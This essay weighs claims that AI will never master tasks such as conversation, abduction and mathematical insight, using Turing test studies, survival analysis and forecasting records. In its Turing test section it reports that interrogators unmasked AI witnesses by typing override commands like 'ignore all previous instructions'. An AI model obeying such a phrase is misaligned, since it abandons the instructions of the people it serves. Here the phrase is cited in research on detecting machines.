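Rapaport argues that Landgrebe and Smith assert that no type of mathematical model will ever fit conversation, but give evidence only that no existing type does. The book's own wording supports his criticism, since it says that conversation doesn't fit any "known type" of mathematical model. To show that no new type will appear, they cite the pessimism of great physicists such as Heisenberg and Feynman. Rapaport answers that physicists before Newton might have been just as pessimistic about physics.

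Rapaport also doubts that AGI needs a full model. People miss puns and panic in emergencies, yet they drive cars and cope with a complex world using a very incomplete picture of it. Landgrebe and Smith (2023) had written in *Why machines do not understand* that a computer can at best partly emulate the mind, as a forecast partly emulates the weather, but partial forecasts are good enough for planning a harvest. Rapaport compares their argument to saying that nobody can reach the moon because no ladder is long enough.

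Landgrebe and Smith denied that they had ever demanded perfection. They said nobody knows how to emulate intelligence at any level of exactness, even the intelligence a parrot uses to find food in a new situation. This answers the charge of perfectionism, but it still assumes that engineers must understand how that intelligence works before they can emulate it.

In *Is Intelligence Non-Computational Dynamical Coupling?* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Simon grants that nobody can predict the exact path of a particular hurricane or the choices of a particular person. But a computer can generate a realistic hurricane, and it might likewise produce a human-level mind without copying anyone's. He compares this to the drum machines of the 1980s, which couldn't reproduce a human drummer's timing but still made music.

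Simon also questions how well people cope with complexity. They can't predict next month's weather, so they pack both suntan lotion and an umbrella. Exact solutions are also often unnecessary. The equations for several bodies pulling on one another generally have no exact solution, yet NASA steered a spacecraft into an asteroid 160 metres wide and 7 million miles away.

Landgrebe and Smith have since conceded more than they seem to realise. In their 2026 paper they say that they are strict materialists and don't claim that the brain would be uncomputable if somebody knew its equations and starting state. They argue that nobody could measure the roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles. They call this the "in-practice unobtainability" of the models, which is very close to Rapaport's reading. In the same paper they still say that no machine will ever achieve AGI.

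### The prediction about conversation

Their case rests mainly on conversation, which they argue AGI requires and no machine can master. In 2019 they gave three reasons why machines can't master it. First, a remark can depend on everything said earlier, and no known kind of mathematical model handles such a process. Second, people can say so many different things that nobody could collect enough examples. Third, much of what people mean is not in their words.

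Landgrebe and Smith predicted that most people talking to a machine would soon notice that it had no intentions, even if it were trained on far more data. Their evidence was good for its time. Chatbots gave bland replies and contradicted themselves, and GPT-2 had answered only 4.1% of the questions in a standard test correctly. The only exception they allowed was that somebody might propose a new type of mathematical model.

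In the 2022 book they predicted more specifically that machines would answer an urgent cry for help by asking a routine question and would fail to understand puns. Google's language model PaLM had already explained a pun about a whale's "pod" in April 2022, four months before the book came out. Three months after the book's publication, ChatGPT gave sensible advice on Bender and Koller's bear example.

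### What the Turing tests found

The best evidence on whether people can tell a machine from a person comes from the test Alan Turing proposed in 1950, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with one of each and decides which is which. For decades no program came close to passing. *Does GPT-4 pass the Turing test?* (2023) reports that the Loebner Prize, an annual chatbot contest, ended in 2020 without ever awarding its grand prize.

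Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, recruited 126 psychology students and 158 people from Prolific, a website for paid research participants. In each game, an interrogator chatted for up to five minutes in two side-by-side windows, one with another participant and one with an AI system, then chose the human. Interrogators guessing at random would pick the machine 50% of the time. Some models received only a short instruction to convince the interrogator they were human, along with background information such as recent news. Others also received the persona of an introverted 19-year-old who likes video games, uses slang and mostly answers in fewer than five words. The table shows how often interrogators took the machine for the human over 1,023 games.

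| System | Students | Prolific volunteers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% |
| LLaMA-3.1 with persona | 45% | 65% |
| GPT-4.5 without persona | 28% | 42% |
| LLaMA-3.1 without persona | 26% | 47% |
| ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s | 18% | 27% |
| GPT-4o without persona | 17% | 25% |

With the persona, GPT-4.5 beat the humans by a statistically significant margin in both groups. ELIZA's poor results show that the interrogators weren't just guessing, although a few chose it as the human because they didn't think an AI would be so rude.

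Landgrebe and Smith's prediction that most people would soon notice they were talking to a machine failed a little over five years after it was published. They could object that the test was easy. The median game had only eight messages, most interrogators made small talk, and a machine posing as a bored teenager who types four words at a time has few chances to slip up. Interrogators who said something bizarre, or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions", were right most often, but few tried this. *Book your room in the Turing Hotel!* (2026) similarly argues that the classical test covers only a narrow slice of natural conversation.

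Later studies help a little with this objection. *Who are you?* (2026) reports that language models have performed strongly on several tests of this kind since 2023. In *The Collective Turing Test* (2025), people read group discussions written by humans and by AI, and longer discussions were not significantly easier to tell apart. But the participants couldn't ask probing questions. *Beyond pass or fail* (2026), which compared humans with GPT-4 and GPT-5, found that features of the language predicted which one an interrogator would choose. So people may recognise a machine by its style rather than by its failure to follow the conversation.

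Landgrebe and Smith wrote in 2019 that passing Turing's own test is not a useful criterion for AGI. They proposed a better one, that a machine should be able to discuss an open-ended range of topics with people who make no special effort to accommodate it. Chatbots now do this every day, on subjects their developers never planned for. Landgrebe and Smith's larger claim, that machines cannot master dialogue "in its full generality", has partly failed. No controlled study has tested whether a machine can pass for a person over weeks of conversation with someone suspicious.

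### How the second edition answers language models

Landgrebe and Smith (2025) kept their position in the second edition, which still has a chapter called "Why machines will not master human language". They hold that ChatGPT changed nothing important. They describe a language model as a very long equation that computes a likely continuation of its prompt. They class it as narrow AI, however many subjects it handles, because they think it can respond only to what its training material covers.

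The new edition also covers practical intelligence, the know-how people use but can't put into words. In 2026 they added that nobody could ever collect training data for it. They count looking after young children in a playground among the jobs a machine could never do. That claim still stands, as does the one about the crow if it includes finding food and avoiding predators.

Landgrebe and Smith respond to high test scores by arguing that the tests are unreliable. They cite an OpenAI audit of 138 programming problems that a strong model had repeatedly failed. The auditors found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, such as tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that several companies' models could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory. Leading models scored about 23% on a newer test with private code when it came out, compared with more than 70% on the old one, though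 the new problems were also harder. Landgrebe and Smith say that a broken test doesn't show that the ability is missing, and that the audits don't prove their thesis.

They then make a testable prediction that machines will fail if examiners keep their material secret and keep renewing it, because machines can't cope with sequences of symbols that were absent from their training. This prediction has failed, at least in the strong form they gave it. GPT-3 was already adding numbers it had never seen added. GPT-6 Astra finished ARC-AGI-3's unpublished games, and an AI has proved a theorem that nobody had proved before, so the proof can't have been leaked.

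### Larson and the missing theory of guessing

Rapaport also corrected Landgrebe and Smith on a small matter, their suggestion that nobody had worked on the logic of *abduction*. Abduction is reasoning from a surprising fact to its best explanation, and the computer scientist Erik Larson put it at the centre of his 2021 book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*. It is one of three kinds of inference:

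- *Deduction* applies a rule to a case. All number 9 buses stop at the hospital, and this is a number 9, so it will stop there.
- *Induction* generalises from cases. The number 9 has been late every morning this month, so it will probably be late tomorrow.
- *Abduction* guesses a cause. The number 9 is twenty minutes late and there are sirens up the road, so there has probably been an accident.

Larson argued that older AI, built on hand-written rules, performed deduction and that machine learning performs induction. He wrote that general intelligence also needs abduction, which is inferring an explanation from the facts. An abductive conclusion could easily be wrong, and the facts don't include a list of possible explanations to choose from. According to Larson, nobody knows how to program abduction, and adding more data to an inductive system wouldn't help because abduction is a different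 kind of inference.

Simon's summary of Larson, that computers "will never get abduction", is stronger than what Larson wrote. Larson called the possibility of true AI an open scientific question. The "myth" of his title is that true AI is inevitable and that researchers are already on the road to it. He argued from the absence of a theory, not from a proof that there can't be one. So the book contains no universal claim, and the part that can be tested against later systems is his claim that induction on ever more data would not produce abduction.

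Medical diagnosis is a good test, since a doctor has to think of the disease that would explain a patient's symptoms. In June 2023, a little over two years after Larson's book, Zahir Kanjee and colleagues reported in *JAMA* how GPT-4 had done on 70 difficult published cases. Its list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 64% of them, and its first choice was right in 39%. In 2025 Microsoft researchers tested a system built around OpenAI's o3 on a more realistic task. It started with a short description of the patient and had to decide which questions to ask and which tests to order. It diagnosed about 80% of the cases correctly, while experienced doctors averaged 20%. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they were mostly generalists and weren't allowed to look anything up, but the system was much better at guessing explanations for the same cases.

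Forming new scientific hypotheses is closer to what Larson had in mind. In February 2025, Google's AI co-scientist, a group of cooperating language models, took two days to suggest how certain pieces of parasitic DNA spread between species of bacteria. José Penadés and his team at Imperial College London had spent years reaching the same answer, which they hadn't yet published. But one of their earlier papers contained an important clue, so the system had less to work out than the first reports implied.

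After ChatGPT appeared, Larson continued to argue in his newsletter, *Colligo*, that language models of any size are inductive systems. That may accurately describe how they learn, but if text can teach a model about causes, as Pearl came to accept, then detective stories and case reports can teach it to guess at them. Larson's premise that nobody has a theory of abduction has held up fairly well, because the developers of these systems never wrote one, but he was wrong to assume that they would need one.

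### Limits that mathematicians have proved

Some limits on computers are not in doubt. The best known is the *halting problem*, which is to determine, for any program and any input, whether the program will eventually stop or run for ever. Turing proved the essential result in 1936. Suppose that somebody has written a function called `halts` that always gives the right answer. Then anyone can write this:

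```
def contrary(program):
    if halts(program, program):
        while True:
            pass
```

1. `contrary` takes the text of a program and asks `halts` whether that program would stop if it were given its own text as input.
2. If the answer is yes, `contrary` loops for ever. If the answer is no, it stops.
3. Now run `contrary` on its own text. If `halts` predicts that it will stop, it loops for ever, and if `halts` predicts that it will loop, it stops.
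4. Either way `halts` gave a wrong answer, so nobody can write a version that is always right.

The proof applies to every program anyone will ever write, however much data or computing power it uses. It also applies to quantum computers, which can compute some things faster than ordinary computers but can't compute anything that ordinary computers can't. *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) lists several predictions that "no machine will ever" do something, including beating a top professional at go, and notes that all of them turned out to be wrong. It makes two exceptions, one of which is the prediction that no machine will ever compute something a Turing machine (Turing's idealised computer) can't. Even that prediction could fail if someone discovered a physical process that computes more than Turing machines can, though nobody has found a sign of one.

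Landgrebe and Smith cite the halting problem as their model of impossibility, but Rapaport found no comparable proof in their book. Turing's proof specifies the task exactly and covers every possible method. It also rules out much less than people tend to assume, because software can still correctly determine whether a great many programs will halt, even though no program can do so for all of them.

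The halting problem seems to limit people too. Imagine a program that searches for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, where *n* is greater than 2, and stops when it finds some. Proving that it never stops means proving Fermat's last theorem, which took mathematicians more than 350 years. Nobody has shown that people could settle every such case, even with unlimited time. A critic who uses the halting problem to argue that machines will always fall short of people would have to show this, and Penrose tried but failed to do so.

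## Which arguments failed fastest

Turing's proof about the halting problem has held for ninety years, but many of critics' claims about what AI could never do have already failed. The table covers twelve of these claims, two for each form of argument. A machine could in principle have refuted any of them. The numbers in brackets are years from publication to failure, or to December 2026 for claims that still stand.

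| Claim | Form | Scope | Published | First demonstration | Routine performance | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep learning can't turn a product description into a codebase (Chollet) | Data | Method-bound | May 2017 | Mar 2023 (5.8) | 2026 (about 9) | Failed |
| Deep learning can't reason, however much data it gets (Chollet) | Data | Method-bound | May 2017 | Dec 2024 (7.6) | Sept 2026 (9.3) | Failed |
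| AI can't do without people to sort raw data (Gray) | Labels | Universal | May 2019 | Jan 2021 (1.7) | Nov 2022 (3.5) | Failed |
| People will always have to check AI's output (Tubaro and colleagues) | Labels | Method-bound | Apr 2020 | None (6.7) | None (6.7) | Standing |
| Simple sums are beyond any pure language model (Bender and Koller) | Text | Method-bound | July 2020 | May 2020 (0) | Late 2024 (4.4) | Failed |
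| No text-trained machine will learn that pushing a table moves what is on it (LeCun) | Text | Method-bound | Jan 2022 | Nov 2022 (0.8) | After mid-2024 (2.5 to 4.9) | Failed |
| No computer will write a short story (Fletcher) | Stories | Universal | Feb 2021 | Nov 2022 (1.8) | Sept 2024 (3.6) | Failed |
| No computer will write a good novel (Fletcher) | Stories | Universal | Feb 2021 | None (5.8) | None (5.8) | Standing |
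| No computer will have mathematical insight (Bishop) | Consciousness | Universal | Jan 2021 | May 2026 (5.3) | Oct 2026 (5.8) | Failed |
| Chatbots will always be open to disgrace like Tay's (Bishop) | Consciousness | Universal | Jan 2021 | None (5.9) | None (5.9) | Standing |
| Most people will soon notice that they are talking to a machine (Landgrebe and Smith) | Mathematics and logic | Universal | 2019 | Mar 2025 (5.3) | Mar 2025 (5.3) | Failed |
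| No machine will rival a crow (Landgrebe and Smith) | Mathematics and logic | Universal | Aug 2022 | None (4.3) | None (4.3) | Standing |

Several of these dates are judgement calls. Gray's claim is the loosest fit. She told The Verge that there is "no way around the need for people to sift through" unstructured data, but she was partly describing the companies of 2019. She and Suri had already described the moving last mile in January 2017, in *The Humans Working Behind the AI Curtain*. Counting from that date would raise the time to failure from 1.7 years to 4.

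The first demonstration of an ability may also come later than the date when a model first had it. ChatGPT could answer LeCun's question about the table in November 2022, but an earlier model might have answered it if somebody had asked. Statisticians call this *left censoring*, which means knowing that an event happened before a certain date but not when (D'Arrigo, Leonardis and colleagues, 2021, *Methods to Analyse Time-to-Event Data*).

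When the argument about stories failed depends on how good a story has to be to count. Sapiens' *Why AI Will Never Fully Capture Human Language* opens with a novel narrated by a car. In 2017 the technologist Ross Goodwin equipped a car with a camera, a GPS and a microphone for a drive from New York to New Orleans, and software turned their signals into sentences, some of them coherent. If the result counts as a bad novel, Fletcher's claim about the world's worst novels was false at least three years before he made it.

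### The order by form

With two claims per form, the median time to failure is halfway between the two claims' times. If one claim has not failed yet, its time is unknown, so the median has only a lower limit.

| Form | Median years to first demonstration | Median years to routine performance |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.4 | 3.5 to 4.7 |
| Stories | More than 3.8 | More than 4.7 |
| Labels | More than 4.2 | More than 5.1 |
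| Mathematics and logic | More than 4.8 | More than 4.8 |
| Consciousness | More than 5.6 | More than 5.8 |
| Data | 6.7 | About 9 |

The arguments that text can't give understanding failed fastest by a wide margin, measured by first demonstrations. Measured by routine performance, they failed only slightly faster than the arguments about stories, and the claim about sums failed more slowly than the claims about labels and short stories. GPT-3 got every two-digit addition right in May 2020, but nearly three years later *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of research on these models' abilities, still reported poor results on large numbers. One reason is that the software splits long numbers into fragments unpredictably. Models also did better on numbers that appear often in text. If the claim covers only sums as small as "three plus five", performance was probably routine by 2022, and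 the text arguments regain much of their lead.

A system may also exist months before the public can use it. When OpenAI announced its gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, its researcher said it would not release a model that good at mathematics for several months, as Willison recorded. The delay was longer for software, because dependable engineering is much harder than writing one small game. On SWE-bench Verified, a test that asks models to fix real problems in Python projects, the best score was 71.7% after OpenAI announced o3 in December 2024 and only 80.9% a year later, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*. It would therefore be too early to date routine success before 2026.

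### Counting the claims that still stand

Eight of the twelve claims have failed, and the median time to failure for those eight is about 3.5 years. That figure understates how long such claims typically last because it leaves out the four that have not failed. D'Arrigo and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented example in which doctors follow ten patients for a year. Five die of heart disease, after 80, 120, 180, 230 and 250 days, so the median for those five is 180 days. Of the others, two are alive at the end, two drop out of contact and one dies of cancer. Including these five for as long as the doctors could follow them raises the median to 250 days.

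The method that does this is the *Kaplan–Meier estimate*, which Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published in 1958. It works as follows for claims about AI:

1. Put the claims in order of age, using the age at failure or, for a claim that still stands, its age today.
2. At each failure, count the claims that had lasted until then without failing. Call this number *n*, and call the number that fail *d*.
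3. Multiply the surviving share so far by (*n* − *d*)/*n*.
4. When the list reaches the present age of a claim that still stands, take it out of *n* but leave the share alone.

A standing claim thus counts as evidence for exactly as long as people have been able to watch it. *Survival Analysis Part I* gives this as the estimator's purpose, to let each case contribute information for as long as it is known to be free of the event. For the twelve claims and their first demonstrations, the sums are:

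| Years since publication | Claims at risk (*n*) | Failures (*d*) | Step | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12 | 1 | 11/12 | 92% |
| 0.8 | 11 | 1 | 10/11 | 83% |
| 1.7 | 10 | 1 | 9/10 | 75% |
| 1.8 | 9 | 1 | 8/9 | 67% |
| 5.3 | 7 | 2 | 5/7 | 48% |
| 5.8 | 5 | 1 | 4/5 | 38% |
| 7.6 | 1 | 1 | 0/1 | 0% |

The number of claims at risk drops from nine to seven between 1.8 and 5.3 years because one claim failed and the claim about the crow is only 4.3 years old. The median is 5.3 years, when the surviving share first falls below half. That is nearly two years longer than the figure for the failed claims alone. If the test is routine performance instead, the median is 5.8 years, and no claim fails in its first two and a half years.

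The 0% at the bottom is based on a single claim, the only one in the list still at risk at 7.6 years, which happened to fail.

### How far to trust the ranking

Twelve claims can't pin down a median. D'Arrigo and colleagues give a formula by the statistician Major Greenwood for the variance of the surviving share *S*, which is *S*² times the sum of *d*/(*n*(*n* − *d*)) over the failures so far. At 5.3 years this is

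0.476² × (1/132 + 1/110 + 1/90 + 1/72 + 2/35) ≈ 0.022.

The standard error is 0.15, so a rough 95% interval for the share of claims still surviving runs from 18% to 77%. That interval is too narrow because the method assumes that claims fail independently, but ChatGPT refuted two of them at once, and Chollet made both of the data claims in one essay.

The results depend more on which claims are included than on the arithmetic. Landgrebe and Smith also predicted in 2022 that machines would fail to understand puns and would answer a cry for help with a routine question. Both predictions failed within three months. Including them would cut the median for mathematics and logic from more than 4.8 years to less than 3, and move that category from fourth place to second.

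Another assumption is that cases that enter early and late have the same chance of surviving. This is false for claims about AI, because AI improved much faster after 2020 than before. No system came close to refuting Chollet's claims in their first three years, whereas ChatGPT came out within ten months of LeCun's. Chollet's 2017 claim about software failed only four months after Fletcher's 2021 claim about short stories. So the data arguments failed slowly partly because they were made early. Claims from 2022 are less than five years old, so any that have failed must have failed quickly, and any slow failures are still to come.

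The order in the middle is therefore very uncertain. The finding that text arguments failed fastest, measured by first demonstration, is more reliable because the examples left out of the table also failed quickly. The argument about advice on fending off a bear failed within two years and four months, and the one about long division failed within seven months.

### Which premise broke

A ceiling argument can fail because the task never needed the required property, or because machines turned out to have it or acquired it. It can also fail because engineers changed the method, so that an accurate description of the old systems no longer applied. For the eight failed claims, the most likely diagnoses are:

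| Failed claim | Required property | What broke | Was the description of machines right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple sums | A link between words and things | The task did not need it | Yes |
| Conversation | A mathematical model of the human nervous system | The task did not need it | Yes |
| Codebase | Extreme generalization | The task needed less of it than Chollet thought | Mostly |
| Mathematical insight | Conscious understanding | The task did not need it, or machines acquired it | Nobody knows |
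| Table | Physical knowledge that no text contains | Machines acquired it from text | No |
| Short story | Thinking about cause and effect | Machines could have it | No |
| Sorting raw data | Human labels | The method changed | Yes, in 2019 |
| Reasoning | Extreme generalization | The method changed | Mostly, in 2017 |

Chollet's two claims rest on the same property but seem to have failed differently. GPT-4 wrote its game without a separate reasoning stage, so a new method can't be the main reason the claim about software failed. There is so much code to train on that a network can write a lot of software while generalizing only locally. Scores on the ARC puzzles rose sharply only when OpenAI trained a network to reason at length before answering, which is closer to the change of direction Chollet had recommended.

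In most of these cases the critics described the machines well. Bender and Koller's pure language model has seen only text, and Landgrebe and Smith are still right that nobody can model a nervous system. The critics' mistake was to infer from such facts that machines could not do a particular task. This helps explain why they so rarely feel refuted, since every fact they started from may still be true even though the predicted limit turned out to be wrong.

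LeCun and Fletcher were wrong about the world as well as about the limit. Text does explain what happens to objects on moving surfaces, and programs built from logic gates can represent causes. Their claims failed within two years, but the claims about sums and labels failed just as quickly, even though they rested on sounder descriptions. The kind of mistake therefore doesn't predict very well how quickly a claim fails.

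How quickly an argument failed seems to depend at least as much on the difficulty of the critic's example as on the quality of the argument. The arguments that failed fastest relied on tasks that children or untrained adults can do, such as adding three and five, knowing what happens to a cup when someone pushes the table, recognizing a couch and making up a short story. The slower failures involved professional software, research mathematics and fooling an adult interrogator for five minutes. Critics of text-only training had good reason to choose very easy examples, since a system that fails them looks foolish, but the next model is also likely to get easy examples right.

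### Claims that nothing has tested

Several well-known claims are missing from the table because nobody has tested them. They include Marcus's claim of January 2018 that deep learning needs other techniques to reach AGI, Kelly's 2019 argument that an AI can't be an artist, Gray's example of silent anger, and Browning and LeCun's line about the heat death of the universe. Counting them as survivors would overstate how well arguments for permanent limits have held up.

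Adding these four claims to the calculation as survivors raises the surviving share after 5.3 years from 48% to 60% and the median survival time from 5.3 years to 7.6. The increases come only from including these claims, not from any change in AI or new experiment.

Searle's and Koch's arguments from consciousness look durable because they set no limit on what machines can do, so nothing a machine does can refute them. Bishop's claim about insight would be just as hard to refute if it covered only an experience, as would Bender and Koller's claim about meaning if it covered no task, but then neither claim would predict anything.

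People also apply untested claims to systems the claims didn't cover. Browning and LeCun's line about the heat death of the universe was about systems trained on language alone. In October 2023, The Hedgehog Review applied it to "word-prediction engines such as GPT-4", although OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on images as well as text.

### Were other people any better at this?

A claim that failed after two years looks foolish in hindsight, so a fair judgment of the critics depends on what well-informed people who had made no such claims expected at the time. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a survey of researchers who had published at two leading machine learning conferences in 2015. Between May and June 2016, 352 of them answered, 21% of those invited. Each gave probabilities for when AI would reach some of 32 milestones, and Grace and colleagues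 combined the answers to estimate the date by which each milestone had a 50% chance of being reached.

| Milestone | Date with a 50% chance | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Write Python code for simple algorithms such as sorting a list | 2024 | Codex, 2021 |
| Write a high-school history essay that earns a high grade and passes plagiarism detectors | 2026 | ChatGPT, November 2022 |
| Match the best students in the Putnam, a very hard mathematics contest | 2050 | 2026 at the latest |
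| Prove theorems that top mathematics journals would publish | 2059 | 2026 |
| Write a *New York Times* bestseller | 2049 | Not yet |

The milestone for research mathematics also required AI to work routinely and on its own, and to come up with the theorems it proved. It is debatable whether AI has met all these conditions. But the researchers gave it a 50% chance of doing so within 43 years, and after ten years AI was settling famous open problems.

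Individual forecasts varied widely around the average. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports the answers of sixteen researchers from the 2016 survey who considered the theorem-proving milestone. Their estimates for a 50% chance of reaching it ranged from 10 to 100 years, with a median of 50. The most optimistic of the sixteen was about right, and the typical one was off by four decades. The typical researcher did allow a 10% chance within ten years, which someone who claimed it would never happen would have ruled out.

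Fifteen researchers' estimates of how long AI would take to write a bestseller ranged from 10 to 90 years. Fletcher's claim about good novels concerns a similar milestone, and neither his claim nor their estimates have been proved wrong yet.

Researchers adjusted their forecasts slowly. Later rounds of the survey asked about the same 32 tasks in 2022 and 2023, and ChatGPT was released between them. According to *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 21 of the forecast dates moved earlier and 11 moved later, and the average shift was one year.

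The 2016 survey is a lenient standard for judging later critics, because they had seen more. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022, is a fairer comparison for claims made that year. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* lists 169 participants, of whom 80 were superforecasters (people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting contests) and 89 were experts. They spent four months making forecasts and trying to persuade each other.

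The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts by superforecasters and experts with what happened. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which the superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and the experts 8.6%. Across this question and three tests of language models, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%. Both groups expected cheaper green hydrogen and much more carbon capture than the world got, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general.

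Like the critics, most experts underestimated how quickly machines would learn mathematics and writing, and the best forecasters, known as superforecasters, did worse than the experts on these questions. The *Brier score*, a common measure of accuracy, is the squared gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, where 0 is perfect and 1 is as bad as possible. On the Olympiad question, the superforecasters scored 0.95 and the experts 0.84. Someone certain that machines would not succeed by 2025 would have scored 1, which is only slightly worse.

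The critics were more overconfident than the forecasters. A forecaster who gives an event a 2.3% chance admits that it might happen and can raise the figure when the evidence changes, but a critic who has published a proof that it can't happen must first find a mistake in the proof, and few of these critics have looked for one. "Never" is also a much stronger claim than "not by 2025", even if both turn out wrong in the same month.

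Across the 38 settled questions in the tournament, on AI and everything else, individual forecasters failed to beat a rule that just continued the current trend. Epoch AI describes a more successful group, 421 people who forecast AI progress over 2025. Most worked in AI or had studied it, and half expected machines that outdo people at every task by 2030. The best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 2% when the survey opened and 24% after OpenAI announced o3. The group's median forecast for the end of the year was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. Their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified, a software benchmark, was too high, while the revenue of AI companies reached almost twice their forecast. They had a much easier job than the critics, because they forecast only one year ahead and had a recent score to start from. But anyone could have plotted the scores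 on arithmetic or image recognition in 2019, and most of the critics argued instead from what the systems of their day were missing.

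## How to weigh such an argument today

Critics still publish arguments that AI will never do something, and readers have to judge them before the results come in. The record of the older claims suggests six checks.

1. *Fix the scope.* Decide whether the author means every possible machine, one technique, or the products on sale this year. Some authors describe the products and then draw a conclusion about every machine. Others set no limit on AI at all, as when Casilli said in 2025 that developers will keep needing data workers.
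2. *Ask for evidence that the task needs the property.* It isn't enough that people use the property when they do the task. A proof would be better evidence, and so would a long series of systems that lacked the property and kept failing in the same place while they improved at everything else.
3. *Ask what result would refute the claim, and by when.* The author should answer before anyone sees the result, because standards drift afterwards. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, the news media barely noticed, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*.
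4. *Check whether the limit belongs to a method that is about to change.* This is possible without knowing what the new method will be. Rodney Brooks predicted in January 2018 that the next big thing in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, and that somebody had already published papers about it. It turned out to be language models, which rest on a paper from June 2017, as Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, recalls. He had no idea in 2018 that it would be those.
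5. *Look at the trend on the nearest measurement.* If scores on a similar task have climbed every year, the author needs a reason why they should stop just short of the claimed limit.
6. *See whether the author has revised earlier claims.* Pearl reconsidered one of his own proofs after ChatGPT came out, which is a good reason to take his remaining doubts seriously. Landgrebe and Smith retreated to saying that nobody could obtain the models in practice, but kept their "never".

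### How much an argument should move a belief

An argument can sound convincing and still be no evidence. What matters is how often critics make it about limits that hold, compared with limits that fall. The rule for updating a belief is

odds after = odds before × P(argument | limit holds) / P(argument | limit falls).

An argument's *likelihood ratio* is how often critics made it about limits that held, divided by how often they made it about limits that fell. Suppose a reader gives a claimed limit a 25% chance of holding, which is odds of 1 to 3. If critics said "that would take real understanding" of 60% of the limits that held and 60% of those that fell, the ratio is 1, and hearing the argument again should leave the odds unchanged. If they said "the laws of physics forbid it" of 60% of the limits that held and only 10% of those that fell, the ratio is 6. The odds become 6 to 3, so the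 reader should now give the limit a 67% chance of holding.

Nobody has collected the real percentages, but some arguments plainly have a ratio near 1. Fletcher's proof, for example, applies to fairy tales, which computers have written, as well as to good novels, which they may not have written, so it gives no reason to expect good novels to stay out of reach. There may be other reasons to expect that, such as how models behaved in tests of long fiction, and each has its own ratio.

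### A starting estimate

The 25% in that example comes from the *rule of succession*, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century. If something has happened *s* times in *n* trials, and nobody knew its chance beforehand, the probability that it will happen next time is (*s* + 1)/(*n* + 2). Suppose a collector finds six tested "nevers", five of which have failed. The chance that the next one tested fails is (5 + 1)/(6 + 2) = 75%, slightly below the observed failure rate of 83%.

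Laplace's rule treats every value of the unknown chance *p*, from 0 to 1, as equally likely at the start. The probability of five failures and one survival is proportional to *p*⁵(1 − *p*), so afterwards the average value of *p* is

∫ *p*⁶(1 − *p*) d*p* / ∫ *p*⁵(1 − *p*) d*p* = (1/56) / (1/42) = 3/4,

with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

The 75% is too high if the collector found failures more easily than survivors. If a failed claim is three times as likely to be collected, because people enjoy retelling it, then the one survivor stands for about three, the count becomes five failures in eight, and the estimate drops to 6/10, or 60%. If it is five times as likely, the estimate drops to 6/12, or 50%.

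Suppose the collector also found four claims that nobody has tested. Counting them as survivors would lower the failure rate from 75% to 50% (6/12), and counting them as failures would raise it to 83% (10/12). Neither is justified, so it is better to leave them out and remember that the 75% applies only to claims that get tested. If six claims in ten ever get tested, a new claim has a 45% chance of failing, a 15% chance of surviving a test and a 40% chance of never being tested.

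These counts are invented. The twelve claims dated earlier, eight of which failed, would give 9/14, or 64%, before any correction. The rule also treats all claims as the same kind of thing, though a claim about chatbots has little in common with a claim about robot hands. The estimate is therefore only a starting point, and the six checks should move it a long way up or down.

### The letter to *Nature*

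"Why AI will never be able to acquire human-level intelligence" appeared as a letter in *Nature* in January 2025, according to the Orange Pill Wiki page *Thompson's Nature Letter (2025)*. The wiki is unsigned, and its summary may not match the letter. It lists four authors, including the philosopher Evan Thompson, and presents the letter as a statement of the *enactive* view, which holds that a mind is something a living body does in dealing with its surroundings. That is a little odd, because another of the four, Gualtiero Piccinini, has long argued that the brain computes.

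By this account, language models appear to lack three capacities:

- *Generalization* means recognizing abstract patterns, which people do by drawing on what they have seen, heard and touched.
- *Representation* means having a model of the world good enough to foresee what an action will lead to.
- *Selection* means choosing what is relevant from a flood of information. A hungry person walking through a market notices the bread.

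The strongest version of the argument is that engineers can't add these capacities one at a time, because the capacities depend on things mattering to the system, and nothing matters to a computer the way it does to a living thing. A living thing has to eat and avoid injury, so some things matter to it, and that is why it notices the right facts and learns the right lessons.

The evidence is what one kind of system, language models, appeared to lack in one year, but the conclusion covers all AI. Similarly, the evidence that intelligence needs a body is that every intelligent creature so far has had one. This shows how animals became intelligent, but it doesn't rule out other ways.

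Results on the closest available test also count against the argument. The ARC-AGI-3 games require generalization and a sense of what each action will do, and the standard test conditions add a modest form of selection, because a model has to choose which notes to keep. The best score under those conditions rose from almost nothing to 81.2% during 2026, and none of the systems had a body. But a grid of coloured cells is much simpler than a market, so defenders of the argument could fairly ask for a harder test.

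In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* (*Nature*, February 2026), Chen, Belkin and colleagues argued the opposite, that it does. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes their reply to the objection that intelligence requires a body. They wrote that people would call a disembodied alien intelligent if it talked to us by radio, and that Stephen Hawking's disability did not diminish his intelligence. They also accused their critics of a bias towards humans. Daily Nous carries the fair response that no serious expert thinks intelligence requires a specifically *human* body.

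Another weakness of the Hawking example is that he fell ill at about 21, after a childhood of running about and handling things. His case shows that a person can stay intelligent with very little movement, but the letter's title is about how a system could acquire intelligence. The disembodied alien is imaginary, so it can't show that a mind could develop without a body.

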